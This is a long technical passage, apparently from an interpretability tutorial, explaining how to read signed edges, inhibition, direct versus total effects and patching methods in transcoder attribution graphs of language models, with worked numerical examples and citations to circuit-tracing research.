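Attribution graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. Two of those methods were also classifiers, trained on the model's average activations for each step, and they did little better than chance. So the advantage doesn't come only from training on labelled examples.

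The graph classifier is less impressive as a practical alarm. To catch 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct ones. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, it would flag about 79% of the correct steps. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so nearly every alarm on those would be false. Zhao and colleagues don't propose the classifier as an everyday tool, since building a graph for each step takes too much computation. They also found that the signs of an error differ greatly between types of problem.

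The comparison doesn't show how much the influence scores contribute, because the classifier uses them together with activations, graph shape and output probabilities. The classifier also predicts errors from correlations, so it doesn't show whether the features in the graph caused those errors. Zhao and colleagues then changed individual transcoder features that their analysis had singled out, and in some cases this corrected the model's reasoning.

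## Reading negative edges between active features

Influence scores don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, but the raw edges keep their signs. A negative edge means the source lowered the target's preactivation. Only active features have nodes in the graph, so the target fired anyway, and other inputs must have outweighed the inhibition.

### Inhibition that other inputs outweighed

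Suppose a feature with a ReLU and no constant receives 3 from its positive inputs, while one other feature suppresses it.

| Suppressor's edge | Target's preactivation | Suppressor's normalized edge |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| −5 | −2 | None, because the target is not in the graph |

If a target feature's other inputs add up to 3, an edge of −2 reduces its activation from 3 to 1. A contribution of −3 or lower would make the feature inactive, and the graph would then omit its node and every edge into it. An attribution graph can therefore show inhibition only when the inhibited feature remains active.

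The same reasoning limits how much of an active feature's input can be negative. Let $P$ be the sum of its positive edges and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of its negative ones. The feature fires only if $P - N + \beta > 0$. If the constant $\beta$ is zero or negative, $N$ must be smaller than $P$, so the negative edges supply less than half of the feature's normalized input. Logits have no activation function, so the edges into a logit can all be negative.

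Feature activations are never negative, so an edge from a feature always has the same sign as its fixed weight.

### The sign of a path

The sign of a path's contribution is the product of the signs of its edges, so the contribution is negative only when the path has an odd number of negative edges. Dividing by the activations of the intermediate features corrects the contribution's size but doesn't change its sign, because those activations are positive.

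A path with two negative edges helps the output by suppressing a suppressor, which neuroscientists call disinhibition. For example, feature $s$ lowers feature $m$ by 1, and $m$ receives 4 from elsewhere, so its activation is 3. Feature $m$ lowers the logit $y$ by 3, and $y$ receives 5 from elsewhere, so its value is 2. The path from $s$ through $m$ contributes

$$\frac{-1}{3}\times(-3) = +1.$$

If we remove $s$, $m$ rises to 4 and subtracts 4 from the logit, so $y$ drops from 2 to 1. Anyone who traced only positive edges back from $y$ would miss $s$, even though it supports the output.

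The rule gives the sign of one path, not of the source's total effect.

### Inhibition at the logits

Edges into logits have to be read differently because tokens compete for probability. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues find two main paths in its graph. One leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to general sports features, which raise the logits for "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other leads from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

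The negative edges help the answer because softmax makes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits. With the final normalization factor frozen, a source $s$ therefore makes a direct contribution of

$$A_{s\to y} - A_{s\to k}$$

to the logarithm of $p_y/p_k$, the odds of token $y$ against token $k$. Here are four invented features.

| Edge to "basketball" | Edge to "football" | Difference | Odds of "basketball" against "football" |
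|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 2 | × 7.4 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | × 2.7 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | × 7.4 |
| +2 | +2 | 0 | Unchanged |

The feature with edges of −1 to "basketball" and −3 to "football" lowers both logits, but it still makes "basketball" more likely relative to "football". The feature with an edge of +2 to each raises both relative to words that aren't sports, but doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other.

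Suppose the answer, "basketball", has a probability of 65% and "football" has 20%, and a feature has an edge of −1 to "football" and none to any other token. Without this direct effect, the odds of "football" against every other token would be 2.7 times as high, and the probability of "basketball" would be 48%. The feature therefore adds 17 percentage points to the probability of "basketball" without having an edge to it.

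Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the logit and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from parallel paths. Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect. These tests support the overall structure but don't isolate the negative edges to "football", because suppressing a feature removes its positive and negative edges together.

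#### Pushes that all logits share

In the graphs that Hanna and Ameisen build with the circuit-tracer library, an equal change to every logit produces an edge of zero because they subtract the average unembedding vector. In a tool that doesn't subtract it, a feature could have large negative edges to every output node and still have no effect on the prediction, so it is worth checking the tool's output vectors before interpreting these edges.

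Subtracting the average also changes the meaning of the sign, so a negative edge means that the feature raised this token's logit by less than the average token's, or lowered it by more. A feature's edges add up to zero over the whole vocabulary, so any feature that affects some logits more than others has some negative edges. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a feature that adds 3 to one logit and doesn't change the others has edges of 2, −1 and −1. In a real vocabulary, raising one token's logit barely moves the average, so this matters mainly for features that shift the logits of a large part of the vocabulary.

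The subtraction doesn't remove effects shared by only the leading candidates. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the influence in their graphs for choosing between "a" and "an" probably comes from features that detect the need for an article and raise the logits of both words. These features can have strong positive edges to both outputs while contributing little to the choice between them. To see why the model favors one token over another, we need to compare a feature's edges to both tokens or use the difference between their logits as the target.

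Summing logits can hide a neuron's effect on the odds between them. *ADAG* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline for tracing circuits, which its experiments apply to MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. The pipeline scores each neuron by its effect on the sum of the top logits and keeps those above a threshold. A neuron that raises one of these logits by 1 and lowers another by 1 scores zero, although it changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of 7.4. A neuron that raises both logits by 1 scores 2 but leaves those odds unchanged.

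A rival token must also be in the graph for an edge to it to appear. The graph includes output nodes only for enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability. If the model had given "basketball" 97%, the graph would have had one output node and no edges to "football", even if strong inhibition of "football" caused that high probability. Hanna and colleagues' library lets users change the number of logits it attributes from, so an analyst who suspects that a rival was suppressed can include more logits.

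### What pruning and grouping do to inhibition

With absolute values, the basketball features gain influence from their negative edges to "football", just as they would if they promoted it. Clamping deletes those edges, along with any path that works by suppressing a suppressor. A clamped graph is reasonable for listing what promoted an output, but it can't show what suppressed it.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) more simply removes every edge whose absolute value falls below a fixed cutoff. Strong negative edges remain, with their signs intact. But edges into different features have no common scale, so a single cutoff can remove an important inhibitory edge into one feature and keep a trivial one into another.

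Grouping can hide inhibition too, since signed edges of +2 and −2 from two members of a supernode add up to zero. Edges can also cancel on the target side, when a source promotes one member of a supernode and suppresses another. The safest remedy is to split a supernode when its members have strong edges of opposite sign to an important target.

Published diagrams may leave out inhibition by design. In Hanna and Ameisen's main example, an arrow means that the source group increases the target group's activation, so a missing arrow doesn't rule out a negative connection.

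### Recovering the signs after pruning

It's easy to recover the signs if we keep the original matrix. Hanna and colleagues' library computes the full matrix of direct effects before any pruning, and this matrix is signed. The absolute values and normalization belong on a copy, used only to decide which edges to keep. If $M_{ts}$ is 1 for an edge that survived and 0 for one that didn't, the signed pruned graph is

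$$A^{\text{pruned}}_{s\to t} = M_{ts}\,A_{s\to t}.$$

The published pseudocode for edge pruning multiplies this mask by the normalized absolute matrix instead. Code that follows it literally returns a graph with only positive weights, so the analyst has to apply the mask to the raw edges separately.

In the four-node example, the edges $p \to y$ and $e \to q$ both have an edge score of 0.222, so the pruning algorithm ranks them equally. But their raw values are −2 and +1, and the signs show that $p$ directly lowers the logit, while $e$ supports $q$.

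To find the size of a path's contribution, we should divide by the activations recorded when the model ran. Adding up the surviving edges into a feature would give the wrong activation, because pruning has removed some of its inputs. This matters especially for inhibition, which may be spread over many weak edges. Suppose a feature receives +2 from one source and −0.1 from each of ten others. If pruning keeps only the strong edge, the feature appears uninhibited, although the ten negative inputs halved its activation. We can find such cases by comparing $P$ and $N$ for each surviving node in the raw matrix.

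### Whether a sign holds on other prompts

An edge in an attribution graph describes one prompt, and its sign may differ on another. Sign changes are fairly common in other kinds of circuit analysis. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied graphs whose nodes are whole model components such as attention heads. They scored each edge on ten samples of the same task's data and counted the edges that had both positive and negative scores. They excluded edges whose average score was practically zero. The sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on a task of identifying the right name in a sentence, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

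These percentages don't transfer directly to transcoder graphs because the edges measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues' scores are gradient-based estimates of how much an edge helps or hurts performance on a task, averaged over many examples. A transcoder edge is the exact amount the source feature adds to its target on one prompt, given the frozen attention patterns and normalization, so recomputing it on the same prompt gives the same sign. An attention head or MLP also has many functions, so it has more ways to help on one example and hurt on another than a feature that represents a single concept.

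A transcoder edge can still change sign between prompts, but only through attention. The part of the edge that stays in the residual stream is the source's activation times a fixed dot product, divided by a positive normalization factor, so its sign is the same on every prompt where both features fire. The part that passes through attention heads can change sign because it depends on where those heads attend.

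Suppose the residual stream connects two features on the same token with a fixed weight of 0.30, and one attention head would add −0.60 if it attended only to that token. If the head's attention weight on the token is 0.2 on one prompt, the total is 0.30 − 0.12 = +0.18. If it is 0.8 on another prompt, the total is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18. The source feature therefore promotes its target on the first prompt and suppresses it on the second. Before claiming that one feature generally inhibits another, we should check the residual-stream weight separately or compare several prompts.

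Nikankin and colleagues also found that ranking edges by absolute value can select too many negative ones and make a circuit behave less like the full model. They tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges. On the validation data, this improved the match with the full model in three of six combinations of model and task and worsened it in the other three.

Keeping only edges with a consistent sign produced circuits that performed the task better in all six combinations. But used alone, this filter made circuits match the full model less closely in four of the six. So the best treatment of signs depends on whether we want only the parts that help with a task or a faithful copy of the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance.

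### Features that inhibition has silenced

Inhibition may matter most when it suppresses a feature completely, but then the graph doesn't show it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to Ameisen and colleagues' work, provides the main example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names, or for questions with known answers, suppress "can't answer" features.

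When the model answers a question about a familiar person, the "can't answer" features are inactive. The graph shows what promoted the answer, but it omits these features and the inhibition that kept them off. The same gap matters when the model hallucinates an answer, because part of the explanation is why the features that should have stopped it did not fire.

The researchers found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name, "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is inactive for Jordan but active for Batkin has a node in the Batkin graph, where an analyst can find and label it.

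Such a difference doesn't prove inhibition, because a feature can also be inactive for lack of input. To tell these cases apart, we can add the inactive feature to the Jordan graph as an extra target and compute its incoming edges. If it receives +3 from some features and −5 from features for known names, the known-name features suppressed it. If it receives only +0.2 and its bias is −1, it lacked input.

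Ameisen and colleagues point out that analysts can include inactive features in this way if they already suspect which ones matter. The extra node needs protection from pruning because its activation is zero, which makes its outgoing edges and influence score zero too. We can estimate the effect it would have had if active by multiplying its activation on the Batkin prompt by its outgoing weights on the Jordan prompt.

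Finding silent features without a prior guess is much harder, since the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features then switch on. This search would miss a feature that two active features each suppress strongly enough to keep off. If a feature receives +3 and two suppressors each contribute −5, removing one still leaves its preactivation at −2.

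Using the fixed weights between features doesn't avoid the problem, even though these weights exist whether or not the features fire. With millions of features, many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by favoring pairs that are often active together. But if a suppressor always silences its target, the two are never active together, so the filter also discards the weight between them. In a sample of 1,000 features, large negative weights were notably less common among pairs that were ever active together than among all pairs. Ameisen and colleagues had expected this, since a strong enough negative weight can prevent its target from ever firing alongside the source.

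Inhibition can also be hidden in attention. If something stops a head from attending to a token, the head carries little information from that token, and the original graph doesn't show what stopped it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into positive and negative contributions from pairs of features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The pairing of "banana" and "yellow" features raised the scores of heads that respond to matching properties and lowered the scores of heads that respond to mismatches. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed the signs of these contributions.

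To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input to these heads. The matching heads attended less to "banana", the mismatch heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The method records negative contributions at every token position, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important ones and searched by hand.

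## When direct and total effects disagree

A feature's edge to a logit and its signed total effect on that logit can differ in size and even in sign. The difference between them is the indirect effect, the sum over all paths that pass through at least one other feature:

$$\text{indirect}_{s\to t} = T_{s\to t} - A_{s\to t}.$$

When the direct and total effects disagree, often both are correct and measure different things. But the difference between them also depends on which transcoder we chose, and if the transcoder missed a feature, the graph can fail to show a difference that exists in the model.

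### Features that act through other features

In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features contribute to the logit mostly indirectly. They promote a feature for an "A" in the right position, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say _A". That feature promotes "say DA_" features, which promote "say DAG" features, which raise the logit. Attention heads also carry some of the "Analytics" signal straight to the output, but anyone who looked only at this direct edge would badly underestimate the features' influence.

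Ameisen and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the two effects. They set an "Analytics" feature to a negative multiple of its activation and change its output in every layer from 1 to a chosen end layer. Within that range, they hold the MLP outputs at values computed in advance, so other features can't pass the change on. The "say" features are in layers 13 and beyond, so they can still respond if the range ends before layer 13, and most of the indirect effect reaches the logit. As the end layer moves past them, that part of the effect disappears. The graph therefore predicts that the effect on the logit levels off while the end layer is still below 13, then shrinks as the end layer approaches the final layer.

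Arithmetic features can also affect the output mainly through later features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the feature has only a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakens later features for the sum enough to change the prediction. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998.

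An indirect effect can also consist mainly of double inhibition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, features for an English opening quotation mark have weak and mixed direct effects on the features that promote "large". They contribute mainly by suppressing other features that would otherwise suppress the English word.

Ranking features by their direct edges therefore favors those that act near the end of a computation. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, ranks features this way for GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It selects the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. The most influential group promotes large numbers, and many of its features are in later layers. This is a reasonable way to find the features that directly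 promote each year, but it could miss an early feature that acts like "Analytics", even if that feature has a large total effect.

### Opposite signs

If a feature's indirect effect opposes its direct edge and is larger, its total effect has the opposite sign from the direct edge. In the four-node example, feature $p$ lowers the logit by 2 directly and raises it by 4 through $q$, so its total effect is +2.

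Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical example. Doctors suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. Whether its total effect is to raise or lower the risk depends on how likely the women taking it would be to get pregnant without it. Pearl argues that the direct effect is more useful to science here because it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect varies with marital status and other circumstances.

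Direct effects in an attribution graph have a similar advantage. Apart from normalization, the part of an edge's weight that runs through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. A total effect depends on which other features are active. On a prompt where $p$ fires but $q$ doesn't, the path through $q$ is missing and $p$ only lowers the logit. So the total effect of +2 is correct for one prompt but doesn't describe $p$ well in general.

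The biologist Uri Alon classifies small network patterns, including the feedforward loop, in which a source acts on a target both directly and through an intermediate node. Despite its name, the loop contains no cycle. Alon calls it coherent if the direct and indirect routes have the same sign and incoherent if they have opposite signs.

Lindsey and colleagues often find coherent loops. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", its "Texas" features raise the logit for "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features. The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" both directly and through the "Texas" features. The direct edge in a coherent loop understates the total effect but has the same sign, whereas in an incoherent loop like the one formed by $p$, $q$ and the logit, it can have the opposite sign.

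Two other observations by Lindsey and colleagues suggest how incoherent loops could arise in real models. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for "4 + 5" raise the logit of "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step towards the correct answer, 27. These two effects have opposite signs if the target is the logit of "27" minus the logit of "9". Lindsey and colleagues also often find late-layer features that fire just before a likely token and lower that token's logit, perhaps to regulate the model's confidence. One of them lowers the logit of "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely next word. If a "Texas" feature activates both this feature and a "say Austin" feature, it lowers the logit through the first and raises it through the second.

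### Paths that cancel

When opposing routes are equally strong, the total effect is zero. This happens in the four-node example if the edge from $p$ to the logit $y$ is −4 instead of −2, because the path through $q$ contributes +4. The logit is then 1 − 4 + 6 = 3. It stays at 3 if we remove $p$, since the edge from $q$ falls from 6 to 2. But $p$ still has a higher influence score than $q$, because its two routes add 4/11 each instead of cancelling.

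| | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the logit | −4 | 6 |
| Indirect effect | 4 | 0 |
| Signed total effect | 0 | 6 |
| Influence score | 0.727 | 0.545 |

The direct effect of −4 is how much $p$ would change the logit if $q$ couldn't respond. The total effect of zero means that removing $p$ alone wouldn't change the logit. The 0.727 is the probability that a random walk back from the logit passes through $p$, so $p$ belongs in the diagram, but this doesn't mean that $p$ matters more than $q$ to the logit's value.

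Even though $p$ has zero total effect, it can still matter in later experiments. Removing $q$ alone takes the logit from 3 to −3, and removing $p$ as well raises it to 1. So $p$ has no effect on the logit in the intact network, but lowers it by 4 once $q$ is gone. An analyst who had dropped $p$ from the graph because of its zero total would not expect this.

We can measure cancellation without losing the units of the logit. If $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the fixed weights, then

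$$G_{s\to t} = a_s\,\big[(I-|W|)^{-1}\big]_{ts}$$

adds up the absolute contributions of all the paths from $s$ to $t$. For $p$ it gives 4 + 4 = 8, compared with a signed total of 0. For $q$ both numbers are 6, because $q$ has only one path to the logit. A large gap between $G$ and the absolute value of $T$ means that strong paths are working against each other.

### "Direct" depends on the dictionary

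Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable in the model mediates, so adding or removing variables can change which effects are direct. In an attribution graph, the variables are the transcoder's features. In the Copenhagen example, the seven-step path in the per-layer graph becomes a set of direct edges in the cross-layer graph.

Suppose one Copenhagen feature in a transcoder's graph contributes 0.2 to a Denmark feature directly and 0.8 through a second Copenhagen feature. A different, cross-layer transcoder could replace the pair with a single feature that writes to both layers, and its direct edge would be 1.0. The total effect is 1.0 in both graphs. If the two transcoders reproduce the same computation equally well, their total effects should therefore agree better than their direct effects.

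The shorter graph is easier to read and reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". If the transcoder misses one feature in a chain, we can't trace that chain any further back. Partial losses also compound. If each step lost 10% of the remaining influence to errors, 48% would remain after seven steps, compared with 90% after one.

The shorter, cross-layer graph may omit a chain of steps that the model really computes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If this happens in the model, weakening a Copenhagen signal halfway through the layers should also weaken later Denmark features, but the cross-layer graph has no node at that point to represent the change.

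One reason to think that at least some amplification chains are real is that the residual stream in many language models grows exponentially in size from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observe this growth in their 18-layer model too. Normalization divides by the stream's size, so older information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A chain of near-identical features may therefore be needed to preserve that information, even if it doesn't help explain why the model answered "Denmark". I would use the shorter graph to explain that answer, but not to predict what happens if we intervene halfway up the chain.

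Goodfire's results show how much the choice of units can matter. Earlier research on the same task found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The cross-layer feature with the strongest edge to "18" instead mostly promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, and depends little on the starting year. It can promote "62" even when the war began in 1790.

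Goodfire measured only each feature's direct effect on the output. In ordinary text, one of these features fires most strongly on the larger years in passages full of dates, which fits a greater-than role. Goodfire suggests that the output scores may not match this pattern because they measure one feature in isolation, while features interact in the full model. Several features together could still produce the right comparison. The transcoder may also have learned a different mechanism from the neurons, since a model running on it matched GPT-2's predicted token only 59% of the time. In either case, a claim that a unit "directly promotes later years" is incomplete without naming the dictionary.

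### Paths cut off by missing links

Error nodes can make a feature's direct and total effects agree when they should differ. Paths traced back from the output stop at error nodes, so the total effect leaves out any influence that earlier features have through those nodes.

If the transcoder in the original four-node example fails to learn $q$, the logit still gets a contribution of 6, but from an error node.

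| | With $q$ as a feature | With an error node in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of $p$ | −2 | −2 |
| Signed total effect of $p$ | 2 | −2 |
| Influence of $p$ | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Signed total effect of $e$ | 5 | −1 |
| Influence of $e$ | 1 | 0.333 |

The direct edge from $p$ is still exact, but $p$'s total effect in the graph now equals that edge, so $p$ looks like a simple suppressor. The graph predicts that removing $p$ raises the logit by 2, but removing it actually lowers the logit by 2. The local replacement model holds the error at its recorded value, so it doesn't capture the fall in $q$.

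Error nodes therefore make us underestimate the influence of the features behind them, but they can make a signed total too high or too low, because the missing paths may be positive or negative. If we replaced each error node with a feature that has its own inputs and left all existing edges unchanged, a node's influence score for an output could rise by at most the combined score of the error nodes. Here $p$'s score could be at most 0.222 + 0.667 = 0.889, and its true score is 0.667. Signed totals have no such limit, because an error node's small contribution could be the sum of two large ones that nearly cancel.

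Error nodes can leave almost nothing to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them.

Freezing attention patterns also removes links from the graph, without leaving an error node in their place. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues find a clearer gap with prompts about the opposite of "small". The graph omits a crucial step because features for antonyms seem to activate the features for "large" by changing attention. A feature that the answer depends on can therefore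 have a direct edge and a total effect close to zero if it acts through attention patterns.

### When direct and indirect effects add up

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the paths through which a treatment affects an outcome, defines these effects without assuming a linear model. Pearl's natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when we apply the treatment but hold every intermediate variable at the value it would have without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when we withhold the treatment but set the intermediate variables to the values they would have with it. For a feature, "untreated" can mean an activation of zero and "treated" its actual activation.

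With the original edges, the four combinations for $p$ are as follows.

| $p$ | $q$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1, its value without $p$ | 3 |
| On | Held at 1 | 1 |
| Off | Set to 3, its value with $p$ | 7 |
| On | 3 | 5 |

The edge gives the natural direct effect, 1 − 3 = −2, and the remaining paths sum to the natural indirect effect, 7 − 3 = +4. The total effect is 5 − 3 = +2.

Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of undoing that change. In a linear model, undoing a change has exactly the opposite effect of making it, so the difference becomes a sum. Linearity also means that the direct effect is the same whatever values we hold the intermediate variables at.

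In nonlinear systems, direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. But the treated patient takes both and recovers, so the total effect isn't zero.

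A transcoder feature can behave like this patient. Suppose a target feature receives 2 from a source directly and 2 through another feature, and has a constant of −3, so its activation is 1. Either input alone leaves its preactivation at −1, so the feature stays off. The natural direct and indirect effects on its activation are therefore both zero, but the total effect is 1. The linear graph gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is correct for the preactivation, since removing the source lowers it from 1 to −3. But the activation only falls from 1 to 0.

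Logits have no such threshold. If we freeze attention and normalization, each logit is a weighted sum of feature activations plus a constant. The direct and indirect effects on a logit then add up to the total effect, even if intermediate features switch off, provided we count all of those features as intermediate variables. But the sum over paths may give the wrong size for the indirect effect. Ge and colleagues point out that one-step effects in these graphs are linear, but longer ones need not be, because each intermediate feature has a ReLU.

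Suppose $q$ receives 4 from $p$ and −1 from another feature, so its activation is 3. Each unit of $q$'s activation adds 2 to the logit, and $p$ also has a direct edge of −2 to the logit. The path sum gives $p$ an indirect effect of 4 × 2 = 8 and a total effect of 6. But if we remove $p$, $q$'s activation falls from 3 to 0, not to −1, so the actual indirect effect is 3 × 2 = 6. The total effect is still the sum of the direct and indirect effects, −2 + 6 = 4.

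In the original model, attention patterns and normalization also change, so the effects may not add up. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on gender bias in GPT-2. When they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" in one setup, the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. They then treated parts of the network as intermediate variables and set those parts to their values from the other sentence.

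In tests on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect. The heads also acted largely independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all of them together.

The result for single neurons was very different. In the small version of GPT-2, their separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. They may, but a ratio of probabilities would produce a large gap even if neurons didn't interact. For example, if 1,000 neurons each raised the ratio by about 0.47%, those increases would add up to 4.7, but together the neurons would multiply the ratio by about 113. Vig and colleagues found similar results with other measures, but these also use probabilities,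 which are not linear in the logits. Attribution graphs avoid this particular problem because they measure effects on logits.

### Which number to report

The right quantity depends on the question.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Did this feature act on the target without going through another feature? | Direct effect, with the type of transcoder |
| How much would the logit change if we removed this feature and the same features stayed active? | Signed total effect |
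| How much of that change passes through other features? | Signed total effect minus direct effect |
| Why did the model prefer one token to another? | Signed total effect on the difference between their logits |
| Which features should we inspect or keep in a pruned graph? | Influence score |
| What would removing the feature do in the real model? | Measured ablation effect |

When we claim that a feature supports or opposes an output, we should by default report the signed total effect, with the direct effect beside it. If the two have opposite signs, or if the influence score is high but the total is close to zero, we should also list the strongest positive and negative paths. If error nodes account for a large share of the influence on that output, we should report the total only as the effect through the paths the transcoder captured.

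## How well influence predicts the effect of interventions

The quantities covered so far describe the local replacement model, which exactly matches the real model only while nothing changes. To learn whether a feature matters in the real model, researchers change its activation and measure what happens to later features and to the output. Influence scores rank these effects fairly well but predict their sizes poorly, and they can't predict an effect's direction because they are unsigned.

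### Ways to patch a feature

The real model has MLP outputs but no transcoder features, so we ablate a feature by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP output. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and changing each of them while the model runs can apply the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3, and the layer 2 output normally causes part of the layer 3 output. Removing the feature's contribution to layer 2 already changes the layer 3 output, and removing its contribution to layer 3 then changes that output again.

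Constrained patching avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues use it for their ablation tests and the "Analytics" experiment. They record all the MLP outputs in a normal run, subtract the feature's contributions over a chosen range of layers, and hold the MLPs in that range at the resulting values. Later layers run as usual and can respond to the change, but attention patterns stay at their recorded values.

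Iterative patching reruns the transcoder at each layer on the changed residual stream, so features inside the range can respond too. This captures more of the feature's effect, but the responses inside the range come from the transcoder instead of the model, and errors build up with each encoding and decoding. Direct-effects patching freezes all other features, so the intervention has its effect only through direct edges. The library of Hanna and colleagues offers all these methods and uses iterative patching by default.

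The choice of method can reverse the result. Suppose $p$ and $q$ in the four-node example are per-layer features in layers 1 and 2, and we set $p$ to zero.

| Method | Contribution of $q$ to the logit | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, layer 1 only | Falls from 6 to 2 | −2 |
| Constrained, layers 1 and 2 | Stays at 6 | +2 |
| Iterative, layers 1 and 2 | Falls from 6 to 2 | −2 |
| Direct-effects | Stays at 6 | +2 |

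No constrained range captures the whole effect of intervening on a cross-layer feature. A short range leaves the feature's contributions to later layers unchanged, while a long range stops the MLPs within it from responding. A range covering every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so the experiment couldn't measure how they respond.

Constrained patching is also nearly guaranteed to confirm the direct edges. If we subtract the source's contributions from every layer before the target, the target's preactivation must change by the weight of the edge, apart from any shift in normalization. This would happen even if the transcoder were a poor approximation of the model.

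The main test is therefore whether the graph predicts an intervention's effects beyond the first connection. Suppose a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of a token. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C and the token's logit will fall only if the model's own MLPs respond to the weaker signal as the transcoder predicts.

### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

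Ameisen and colleagues tested influence by ablating every feature on 20 prompts, one at a time and over different layer ranges. They measured each ablation's effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without it, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. This effect correlated best with a feature's influence on the logits, less well with its direct edge to the logit, and least with its activation.

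These are correlations between logarithms, averaged over the prompts. If an ablation changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_y$, then

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\Big[\sum_y \pi_y\,\delta_y^2 - \Big(\sum_y \pi_y\,\delta_y\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the probability of token $y$. A feature that moves the logits twice as far therefore causes about four times the divergence. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of two, and points on any rising straight line have a correlation of one. So the test shows whether influence tracks the relative importance of features, but not whether it gives the right size for any effect.

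This result is enough to justify pruning by influence, which only needs a good ranking. It is also evidence that the longer paths in the graph correspond to something in the model, because influence would not predict the effects of interventions better than direct edges do if the paths it adds were mostly noise.

In a second test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues measured effects between features. They ablated each feature, recorded how much each downstream feature's activation changed, and divided that change by the downstream feature's original activation. This puts the effect on a similar scale to influence, which is also a proportion. They then compared the absolute value of the result with the ablated feature's influence on the downstream feature. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, was 0.72. In the plots for three example prompts, few pairs had high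 influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

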